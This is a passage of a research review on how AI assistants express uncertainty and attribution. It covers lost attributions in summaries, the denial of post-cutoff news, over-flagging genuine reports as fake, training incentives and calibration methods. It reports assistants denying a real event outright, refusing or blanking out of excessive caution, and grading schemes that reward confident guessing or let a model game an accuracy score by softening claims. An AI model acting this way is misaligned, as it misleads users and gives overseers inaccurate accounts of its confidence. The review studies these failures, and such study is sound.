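Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift, but they don't give a separate rate for it, so the 30 percent covers every kind of unsupported statement. The sample is also too small to rank the tools. NotebookLM had problems in 2 of its 15 answers and the other two tools in 10 of their 25, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. The tools date from the summer of 2025. The study shows that the error occurs even when the assistant has been given the attributed original.

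In a much larger study published the same year, the EBU (2025), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated tests in which journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their criteria included whether the answers kept opinion apart from fact. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. This category is broader than attribution loss because it also includes answers that credit the wrong source. Sourcing problems were more common than major accuracy errors, which affected 20 percent of the answers.

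People drop attributions too. Gangi Reddy and colleagues hired expert annotators to write reference summaries of what public figures had said, and they illustrate the method with a Fox News contributor's comments on Democrats after the 2021 Capitol riot. In the article, he "concluded" that there was no sign of Democrats doing any soul-searching. The summary's first two sentences use "suggested" and "said", but the last states without attribution that the Democrats don't seem to have any intention of soul-searching. Someone reading the whole summary will probably assume the attribution still applies. Anyone who copies only the last sentence presents a commentator's opinion as fact, and an assistant that picks single sentences out of many documents routinely copies this way.

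Summaries change hedges as well as attributions. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese medical videos with summaries of them. The summaries tended to lose the hesitant phrases of ordinary speech and, to a smaller extent, to gain formal expressions of uncertainty. How much they changed depended on how the researchers set up the summaries. A summary could make a presenter who said, in Japanese, "I sort of think this might help" sound either surer or more scientific than they were.

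Some developers design fact-checking software to preserve attributions. Such software often begins by splitting a text into separate claims, which is also a step in computing the faithfulness scores. *CREDENCE* (2026) instructs the model that splits the text to keep the original reporting verb and never to turn a reported intention into an event. Without this rule, a checker given "the ministry said it would close the plant" could look for evidence that the plant had closed. *CREDENCE* also uses a list of 27 verb forms, including "said", "claimed", "denied" and "confirmed", to detect attributions in the original text.

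### Events after the training cutoff

All these errors concern statements the assistant has in front of it. Recent events are harder, because an assistant may have a single report and no background knowledge to compare it with.

A model can treat an older event as the latest one even when its training data covers newer ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on the latest occurrence of recurring events, such as which city had most recently hosted the Summer Olympics. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4 percent of the prompts and a real but older answer for 81 percent. This is probably because the training text contains many years of articles calling earlier Games the most recent. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models were much worse at fact-checking claims dated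 after their training data.

On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes a test by *Wired*, which asked several chatbots about the attack shortly before 9 am Eastern time that day, using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and that Maduro had not been captured. Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and suggested that any such claims probably came from misinformation. Claude and Gemini answered correctly, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

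ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024, and *Wired* treated the mistake as expected for a model with a cutoff. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disagrees. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. Since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, they blame the automatic step that determines whether to search. Perplexity's spokesman similarly said that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so used less computing power on it. One repeated question can't prove the diagnosis for ChatGPT, but Claude's and Gemini's correct answers on the first morning show that the information was available.

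The training cutoff can explain why ChatGPT had no information about the raid, but not why it denied that the raid happened. Training data that end in September 2024 would not mention a raid in January 2026 whether or not it took place, so the lack of any mention is no evidence against it. Some initial doubt is reasonable because most stories about sudden invasions are false, but that doubt justifies a reply like "I can't confirm this, and my information is more than a year old" rather than a flat denial.

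The two chatbots gave too little weight to the user's account and too much to their own outdated knowledge. Perplexity's answer correctly said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", but few users would have noticed the date in a reply that told them they had probably fallen for misinformation.

### Doubt on request

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studied language models that did have reports of recent events and used them to forecast stock prices and political events. Zhang and Stadie mixed invented reports with genuine ones, all dated after the models' training. They first showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models classified almost every invented passage as fabricated, but they also misclassified many of the genuine ones.

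The chance that a "yes" is correct depends on those two rates and on the share of passages that are invented. In the test, that share was one in five. The last column assumes one in a hundred, which may be closer to what readers of established news outlets encounter.

| Model | Invented passages called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated | Share of "yes" answers that are right, 1 in 5 invented | The same, 1 in 100 invented |
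|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 37% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 32% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 27% | 1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 would tell a user that about 68% of real news passages were made up. An answer that a passage is not made up is much more informative, because the models almost never said this about an invented one.

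When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was invented, the models picked the right one 94 percent of the time. This suggests that the paper's conclusion, that the models can't tell invented news from real news, is too strong. The models could tell which passage looked most suspicious, but when they didn't know how many fakes to expect, they were far too quick to suspect a passage. The question may have contributed, because asking whether something is fabricated implies that it might well be.

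The models expressed far less doubt when the task was to make a forecast. They questioned whether the invented event had happened in only 4 to 6 percent of their explanations for forecasts based on the invented reports. The simplest forecasting system gave the invented event as the reason for its forecast in 95 percent of cases.

Some of this is understandable, because a forecaster told to weigh the evidence will normally assume it is real, and Zhang and Stadie had people check that the invented reports were plausible. But forecasters can accept a report for the sake of argument and still say how much their forecast depends on it, for example by writing "if the single report of a factory closure is right". In one system, a supervising model did write in 29 percent of runs that the event was supported by only one report or was missing from other coverage. These caveats rarely affected the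 forecast, because the system let the supervising model overrule the other models only when it was highly confident.

### "Ambiguous"

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge claims about news events as "real", "fake" or "ambiguous". A language model wrote 4,392 claims about 737 events from November 2025, and people checked them. The tested models judged each claim using the evidence available three days before the event, on the day or three days after it. The correct answer depended on that evidence. With evidence from three days before the event, it was "ambiguous" for 84 percent of the claims.

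| Model | Correct, three days before | Correct, on the day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 67% |
| Answering "ambiguous" every time | 84% | 36% |

Llama 3.3 nearly always gave a verdict, even when there was nothing to base it on. GPT-5.2 was much better than GPT-5.1 at identifying when there wasn't yet enough evidence for a verdict, but slightly worse once there was.

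Xu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.2's answers on the day of the event for the 1,390 claims they considered contradicted by the evidence. It correctly called 83 percent of them fake. It called 147 ambiguous and only 3 real. It returned nothing for the other 83 claims, which Xu and colleagues attribute to safety filters reacting to sensitive subjects. They describe this pattern as excessive caution.

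That may well be right for the blank answers, although an empty reply isn't enough to establish its cause. It is less clear for the 147 "ambiguous" answers. Xu and colleagues discuss one example, a claim that a senior American diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered that the coverage was about the negotiations in general and didn't corroborate the demand. Xu and colleagues say that the evidence contradicted the claim, but they also describe the invented details as merely missing from the evidence. The dataset keeps only the titles, outlets and dates of the web pages it uses as evidence, and headlines could easily omit a private demand. Their own instructions for writing *ambiguous* claims also suggested adding plausible details that the evidence doesn't mention, so GPT-5.2's answer was defensible by that definition.

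Some of the 147 were presumably actual mistakes, but the example doesn't show how many. There is stronger evidence that when GPT-5.2 got a false claim wrong, it almost always expressed doubt instead of calling the claim "real".

### What brings out too little doubt, and too much

How much doubt assistants express seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the evidence. They tend to express too little in tasks that take a document's accuracy for granted, such as summaries, background research and forecasts. They tend to express too much when a user asks whether something is true and they can't check independently, or when a user mentions a recent event and they answer from memory instead of searching.

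| What the assistant is doing | Usual error |
|---|---|
| Summarising or combining documents | Attributions disappear and opinions become facts |
| Using a report to predict or explain something else | It takes the report as true and rarely mentions that it might not be |
| Judging whether an unfamiliar report is genuine | It calls much real news fabricated or unclear |
| Answering from memory about an event after its cutoff | It can deny the event, and show no doubt about its own outdated information |

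There are exceptions, since the models in Jhang's test discounted hearsay even while using it to judge something else, and Llama 3.3 gave confident verdicts even when it could answer "ambiguous". The studies also used different models, which could explain part of the contrast between tasks. Zhang and Stadie's comparison avoids most of that problem because three of the same models both judged and used the same invented reports. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise an article and then asks whether the article is true could therefore get too little doubt in the first answer and too much in the second, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

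## Why would training produce hedges that do not follow uncertainty?

An assistant is trained in several stages, and at least five things in that process could produce hedges that don't follow its uncertainty. Researchers have tested some of these possible causes much better than others.

| Candidate cause | How it could work | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Training text hedges some subjects out of habit | Supported indirectly |
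| Preference training | Raters, or the models that stand in for them, mark hedged answers down | Experiments show the marking down; the effect on assistants has only indirect support |
| Grading | A wrong guess costs no more than "I don't know" | Shown by experiment, in small models |
| Developers' rules | A rule about political balance spreads to factual statements | Conjectured |
| Legal exposure | Companies want protection from defamation suits | Conjectured |

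### Imitating other people's doubt

In the first stage, text prediction, a model gives each possible continuation a probability q, and the penalty is −log q for whichever one actually comes next. Suppose writers put "allegedly" into a certain kind of sentence 90 percent of the time. If q is the model's probability for "allegedly", the average penalty is

−0.9 × log q − 0.1 × log (1 − q)

The training loss is lowest when q, the probability the model gives the word, is 0.9, which is how often writers use it. The strength of the evidence in a case affects q only if it changes what writers write. For "alleged", it often has little effect, because newsrooms keep the word until the verdict.

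People hedge more when they are unsure, so a model that imitates them will pick up some of the link between hedging and doubt. But the hedges it learns from reflect the writer's doubt, which may differ from the model's. An encyclopedia states an obscure footballer's date of birth as plainly as Napoleon's because the writer looked it up. A model trained on that entry can learn the plain style without retaining the date. A model may also give the same account of a famous crime every time, yet hedge it because most of the articles it learned from said "allegedly". Imitation alone could therefore produce too few hedges on trivia and too many on crime.

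*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) suggests that models may be mimicking the language they have seen instead of reflecting their own uncertainty. The paper examined a popular collection of training text and found that, on question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty were more common in answers and expressions of certainty were more common in questions. The certainty in questions may be due to people asking for help with phrases like "I'm sure this is simple, but".

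Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found that the mix of such expressions differs between news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and old books. They also asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions, changing only the social situation. The models answered either with no particular role or while playing a character, such as an employee talking to a boss. Without a role, most models expressed their confidence in words or in numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

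A model's chance of knowing a trivia answer shouldn't depend on whether a king is asking. The models seem to have followed a social script, which they could have learned from human writing, although later training may have contributed. The instructions also told them to play the role.

The same models answered 100 questions in each of nine academic subjects, and expressed uncertainty most often in international law and moral disputes. They expressed it least often in world religions and marketing, so topic sensitivity alone does not seem to explain the pattern. The subjects also differed in difficulty, which could have affected the results. A much more direct test would be to count "alleged" and "reportedly" by topic in a model's training text and compare the counts with the model's own answers, but nobody appears to have done this.

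### Raters and reward models

Most assistants then go through preference training. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. The developer trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If hedged answers get lower scores, the assistant will learn to hedge less, however unsure it is.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that an early open reward model scored hedged answers lowest on questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, confident phrases such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86.

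The human ratings used to train that reward model also went against hedged texts, but only slightly. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47 percent of the texts they chose. The paper attributes this to a bias against uncertainty, but raters who simply choose correct answers could produce the same gap if writers hedge more when they are wrong. A reward model trained on those choices can then learn to penalise the hedge itself, even in correct answers.

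The paper also compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. Before preference training, the models used more hedges than confident phrases, and afterwards the reverse was true. These models are very old, and the versions may have differed in ways other than preference training.

Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one from the 2024 paper, on maths and general knowledge, with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" added before some answers. A good reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking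 it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

Fein and colleagues didn't examine whether assistants pick up this bias from the reward models that train them. There is also some contrary evidence. In a 2023 study cited by Ulmer and colleagues, preference training improved the calibration of the confidence percentages that models state, even though the probabilities they assign to words became less well calibrated.

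These experiments used questions with a correct answer, so they can help explain missing hedges on trivia but not excess hedges on politics. Raters might well reward caution about abortion or a border dispute but penalize it on trivia questions. This is a guess, but it would explain both errors.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers grade answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" even when p is tiny. When asked for Kalai's birthday on three occasions, DeepSeek-V3 gave three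 different wrong dates, although the question had asked for a date only if it knew.

The incentive changes if wrong answers cost points. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

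| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

"I don't know" scores zero in every column, so a model should guess wherever the number is positive, which is everywhere in the first column.

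The argument is about declining to answer, though, which is different from hedging. If a grader only checks for the right city, "probably Lyon" scores the same as "Lyon", so the grading neither encourages nor discourages the "probably". Other pressures could then determine when the model hedges. If the grader treats any expression of uncertainty as a failure, a hedged right answer gets no credit. How much this cause matters for words like "probably" therefore depends on grading details that developers rarely publish.

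Direct experimental evidence shows that the training reward affects how often a model says "I don't know". *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3 8B, a small model that rarely declined to answer, with a reward that gave stated uncertainty the same point as a right answer. Afterwards, the model declined 55.2 percent of the factual questions in the PopQA dataset, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent. If it had answered nearly everything before, its wrong answers fell from roughly 78 to 27 percent of all the questions, while its right answers fell only from 22 to 18 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that changing the reward for "I don't know" shifted the balance between right and wrong answers.

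The Qwen model stopped far short of always answering "I don't know", even though that answer earned the full point every time. Expected scores seem to predict which way training will push a model better than they predict how far.

Developers also have a reason to keep rewarding guesses. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was wrong 25 percent of the time and only moderately good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To cut its errors to 5 percent by declining doubtful questions, the model would have had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers, and few companies would want to sell an assistant that did so.

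A different kind of grading can produce too many hedges. If the grader looks for false claims in a long text, a vague claim is safer than a definite one. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a safeguard against models that exploit this. Each description is allowed a certain number of uncertain phrases, depending on its length. Each additional one multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five reduce it by about 39 percent. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether each phrase was justified, so a model can avoid it by dropping a justified "possibly" as easily as an unjustified one.

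### Rules about balance

Developers also train their assistants to follow written guidelines for behavior. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of mistakes, and its examples of mistakes are wrong medication doses and "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person". This links hedging to possible harm as well as to doubt. A model trained on this principle might reasonably hedge more about a politician's alleged affair than about a river's length, even if it were equally sure of both.

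OpenAI gives its rules different ranks. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, which a user can override only explicitly, and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, which the context can override without anybody asking. An impatient tone might therefore be enough to remove a hedge, but not to make the answer one-sided. OpenAI has since revised the spec, most recently in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), that revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. ChatGPT got this kind of judgement wrong when it denied the raid on Caracas.

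In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models not to convey more or less confidence than they have. It also asks them to give balanced information on contested questions, but without false balance, and to say plainly what the evidence clearly shows. OpenAI has summarised its approach as avoiding steering users and defaulting to objectivity. Neither company tells its models to sound unsure of established facts.

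A rule about balance could affect factual statements because a model learns the rule partly from examples, in which the topic and the type of question tend to go together. Suppose the training answers to "Should the United States have stricter gun laws?", "Should abortion be legal?" and "Should taxes rise?" all present two sides. The intended lesson is that questions about values deserve balance, but the examples fit a different lesson equally well, that questions about guns, abortion and taxes deserve it. A model that learned the second lesson might answer "Is the American murder rate lower than in 1991?" with "Some argue that it has fallen, while others disagree", although the rate is much lower.

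This is conjecture. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with balanced answers to value questions and one without them, and compare how often each hedges on factual questions about the same topics. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political even-handedness may not catch hedges that don't follow uncertainty. OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, uses about 500 questions with different political slants. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing a political opinion of the assistant's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. A needless "reportedly" doesn't count as any of these. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, compares the depth and quality of a model's answers to requests for opposite sides of the same issue, so a model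 that adds too many caveats to both can still look even-handed. A separate score measures whether answers acknowledge opposing views, including through caveats and expressions of uncertainty, so needless hedging could raise it.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating balance from accuracy. It scores the two separately in four models' answers to 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. Its standard for neutrality depends on the type of question, so an answer to a factual question doesn't need the same balance as an answer to one about values.

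| Model | Answers judged neutral | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% |

GPT-5.5 had by far the best record on facts but only the third best on neutrality, so a developer who checked only one of these scores could miss a weakness in the other.

Even here, surplus hedging would probably not lower the accuracy score. An answer fails if it contains a single false claim, but a claim counts as false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and claims too vague to check are excluded before scoring. "The army may have shelled the village" is very hard to contradict. Claude Opus 4.7's answers averaged 17 checkable claims each, and only about 4 percent of those claims were false, yet 41 percent of the answers failed. If a developer trained a model to do well on such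 a score, softening its claims would be an easy way for the model to improve.

### Fear of lawsuits

The Model Spec lists "protecting it from legal and reputational harm" as one of OpenAI's goals. The phrase comes from an overview written mainly for human readers, not from the instructions to the model. It shows that the company cares about lawsuits, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models to write "allegedly" because of them.

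In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia considered a defamation claim over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. The journalist soon worked out that the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

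The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. It noted that OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could produce false information, and that ChatGPT had told the journalist it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

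This decision gives companies a reason to display general warnings and to have their assistants admit when they can't open a document. It gives them much less reason to add "allegedly" to individual sentences, because the warnings that helped OpenAI were of a different kind. "Allegedly" also gives newspapers little protection when they repeat an accusation. The ruling came from one trial court and involved unusual facts, including a reader who had good reason to distrust the answer.

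Lawyers may still have influenced how companies write their guidelines or choose their training examples. If so, models should hedge most on accusations against living, named people, and less on equally upsetting accusations against the dead, whom defamation law generally doesn't protect. Researchers could test this without access to the companies' internal information, but even a clear difference wouldn't prove a legal motive, since models also learn from news written under the same law.

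### A separate control inside the model

These causes can work only if training can change how unsure a model sounds without changing how unsure it is. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked inside three small models and found a property that would allow this.

Researchers collected trivia questions that a model answered with very doubtful wording and others that it answered with very confident wording. For each group, they averaged the model's internal activity (a long list of numbers) at the end of the question. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of possible activity. Pushing the model's activity along this direction made its answers sound less sure, and pushing it the opposite way made them sound surer. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

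To measure uncertainty about the answer itself, they sampled answers repeatedly, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how widely the answers spread over the groups. The table shows how strongly this spread correlated with the doubt in the models' wording.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| NQ-Open | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| PopQA | 0.05 | 0.15 |
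| Average | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The averages probably understate the match. If a model answers "I don't know" every time, its wording is as doubtful as possible, but the method records no uncertainty because the answers all mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Llama declined about 43 percent of the PopQA questions, which may explain much of its correlation of only 0.05 there. On TriviaQA, where it declined only about 5 percent, the correlation was 0.59.

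Even that leaves a lot of room for a model's wording not to match its uncertainty. The result doesn't identify which stage of training caused the mismatch, and the questions were short trivia, with none about crimes or wars. But it makes the general explanation more plausible, because a reward or rule that acted on the wording could shift this direction without changing the model's uncertainty about the answer.

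### Why the two errors go in opposite directions

Suppose a model hedges whenever its chance of being wrong passes some threshold. On quiz questions, reward models and right-or-wrong grading raise that threshold, so the model hedges less. Developers have answer keys for these questions, which makes this pressure easy to apply at scale. Questions about a massacre or a politician's conduct seldom have answer keys, and the habits of news writing, rules about balance and perhaps legal caution lower the threshold, so the model hedges even when it is less likely to be wrong.

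If a model hedged only when its chance of error exceeded 60 percent for trivia and 5 percent for charged topics (both figures are invented), it would flatly state a composer's birth year with a 40 percent chance of error, but write "reportedly" about a massacre with a 10 percent chance of error. It would be responding to uncertainty in both cases, but the thresholds differ so much that a reader comparing the two answers would trust the less reliable one.

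It is well documented that assistants hedge too little on trivia. The evidence that they hedge too much on charged topics comes from weaker studies, so some of the explanations in this section may account for a pattern that is smaller than it looks.

Grading would also lead an assistant to answer a quiz question on a charged subject plainly, whereas imitation would lead it to hedge. Ulmer and colleagues cite a test that comes close to checking this. In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked for the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT got 67 percent of its answers wrong but used phrases like "it appears" in only 7.5 percent of its responses. That fits the grading explanation, but the headline and date of an article aren't themselves controversial, so the test doesn't settle the matter.

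A better approach would be to compare versions of one model from different stages of its training, which some developers publish. Researchers could give each version the same charged and neutral statements, with equally strong evidence for both. If the version that has only learned to predict text already writes "alleged" about crimes that ended in convictions, imitation is the likely cause. If the word appears only after preference training, the raters, the reward model or the developer's rules are more likely causes. *Relying on the Unreliable* made this kind of comparison for exam questions, but nobody seems to have made it for crime, war or politics.

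## Which changes make hedges and attributions more informative?

If training can change how unsure a model sounds without changing how unsure it is, it can also make the two match. Several research groups have done this for words like "probably", with clear gains on factual questions. Nobody seems to have done it for "reportedly" or "claimed", so advice about those words has to rely on newsroom rules and experiments with readers.

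### Training a model on its own doubts

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that makes training examples from a model's own answers.

1. They put a question to the model ten times.
2. They split each answer into assertions, or skip this step if the answers are short enough to contain only one.
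3. They estimate the model's confidence in each answer from how many of the other nine contradict it.
4. They look up a hedge for that level of confidence in a fixed list and work it into the answer.
5. They repeat this for thousands of questions and train the model on the results, so that it learns to write a suitable hedge without any repeated sampling.

The list runs from "impossible" (a confidence of 0.1 or less) through "possible" (0.4 to 0.55) and "likely" (0.55 to 0.7) to "certain" (above 0.9). If two of the other nine answers contradict "Anna Berg designed the bridge", the confidence is 0.78, and the training answer becomes "It is quite likely that Anna Berg designed the bridge". The method never checks who designed the bridge, so it doesn't need an answer key.

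Eikema and colleagues tried this on three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On PopQA, the models' cMFG scores (where 1 is a perfect match between wording and confidence) rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79. Asking the models to express uncertainty, without the training, raised scores only to 0.55–0.59. The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

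A model that attached the same "maybe" to everything would score 0.75, so these scores alone don't prove much. The largest model did use the whole list of hedges, but it described more than half of its PopQA answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one of its sampled answers was "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Oddly, the model is denying an answer it chose itself. The sentence still scores well because its decisiveness and the model's confidence are both near 0. "I don't know, but Roger Michell is one possibility" would be more useful.

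The training also made about one answer in ten match the model's confidence less well. The match worsened most for answers that the model now hedged despite high confidence.

### Asking a model to reflect

*MetaFaith* changes only the assistant's instructions. A second language model writes the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. The prompt describes the assistant as good at sensing how sure it is and gives examples of hedges.

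Liu and colleagues first tested 16 models without any instruction about uncertainty. The models often didn't hedge, and their average decisiveness was close to 1 even when their confidence was very low. The new prompts raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to hedge. Human judges preferred answers from the new prompts to those from the simple request 83 percent of the time.

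How much of this comes from reflection? The researchers also tried prompts with the examples of hedges but without the part about sensing confidence.

| Model (on PopQA) | Simple request | Examples of hedges | Examples and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

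(The ranges cover prompts written by two different models.)

The reflective part, which Liu and colleagues call crucial, helps, but the examples alone produced between half and about three quarters of the gain.

In May 2026, Liu and Cohan tried a prompt of this kind in their study of what each hedging phrase means to a model. It made the phrases harder to tell apart in all four models they tested. The variation between phrases, relative to their average confidence, fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.18 to 0.11 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.17 to 0.12 for Qwen3 32B. Each phrase also became a slightly worse guide to the model's confidence on new questions of the same kind. Liu and Cohan conclude that such prompts can somewhat improve results, but these numbers don't seem to support that. A model that spreads moderate hedges more evenly over its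 answers would get a higher cMFG score even though its phrases became less distinct, so some of *MetaFaith*'s gain may come from this effect.

### Rewards and rewriting

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest gains so far, in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They trained models to put a confidence figure on every sentence, and rewarded both correct answers and figures close to the confidence estimated from repeated sampling. Answers whose figures matched that estimate better than average counted up to twice as much if the model had also predicted how well they would match. A second model then turned the figures into hedges that suited the audience.

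They compared this with the two earlier methods on ten sets of questions, including maths and science.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Llama 3.1 8B: right answers | Qwen3 8B: match | Qwen3 8B: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| New method, figures | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| New method, hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

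(The match is a revised version of cMFG, so it isn't comparable with the earlier scores. The table leaves out the paper's baseline for Llama, whose ten scores are identical to those that *MetaFaith* reported for its best ordinary prompts under the old measure.)

Without any of these methods, Qwen3 8B got 55 percent of the answers right, so Faithful Uncertainty Tuning lowered its accuracy by 17 points here, far more than in the original study. Perhaps a model trained on one-line answers about obscure people stops working through maths problems properly. With *MetaFaith* prompts, GPT-5 scored only 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, so two small models with the right training scored higher than much stronger ones.

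In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) edit a model's finished answers without changing the model. Their system estimates how confident an answer will sound to different readers and corrects that estimate using past answers marked right or wrong. It then looks up hedges that convey the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58 percent. But the correction requires known correct answers, which seldom exist for a disputed massacre or an unfinished trial.

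None of these four studies was designed to test charged topics or attribution verbs. In principle, the methods that match wording to the model's own confidence should help with charged topics. If a model gives the same account of a well-documented massacre every time, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would pair that account with "certain", even if newspapers often wrote "reportedly". But a model trained on trivia may still use hedges and attributions as it did before when the subject is a war. Developers could check this by running the crossed design (strong and weak evidence on neutral and charged topics) before and after the training.

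For attribution, the methods would need separate estimates of the model's confidence that the source made the claim and that the claim is true. The list of hedges has no entry for a model that is sure of the first and unsure of the second.

### Rewriting one paragraph

Suppose an assistant writes this about an invented leak:

> A chemical plant in Varnholt reportedly leaked solvent into the river in March, killing thousands of fish. The company claims that only 200 litres escaped. The plant's manager allegedly falsified safety records, and a former inspector allegedly took bribes.

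If the assistant has the documents, it could write this instead:

> The regional environment agency said on 2 April that a chemical plant in Varnholt had leaked solvent into the river on 4 March, killing about 6,000 fish. It cited water samples and a count of dead fish. The company accepts that there was a leak but says 200 litres escaped, not the 3,000 the agency estimated. Prosecutors have charged the plant's manager with falsifying safety records. He denies the charge, and his trial begins in January. In 2025, a court convicted a former inspector of taking bribes.

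| First version | What changes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "reportedly leaked" | The agency, its evidence and the date replace the adverb | Readers can check the report and see how old it is |
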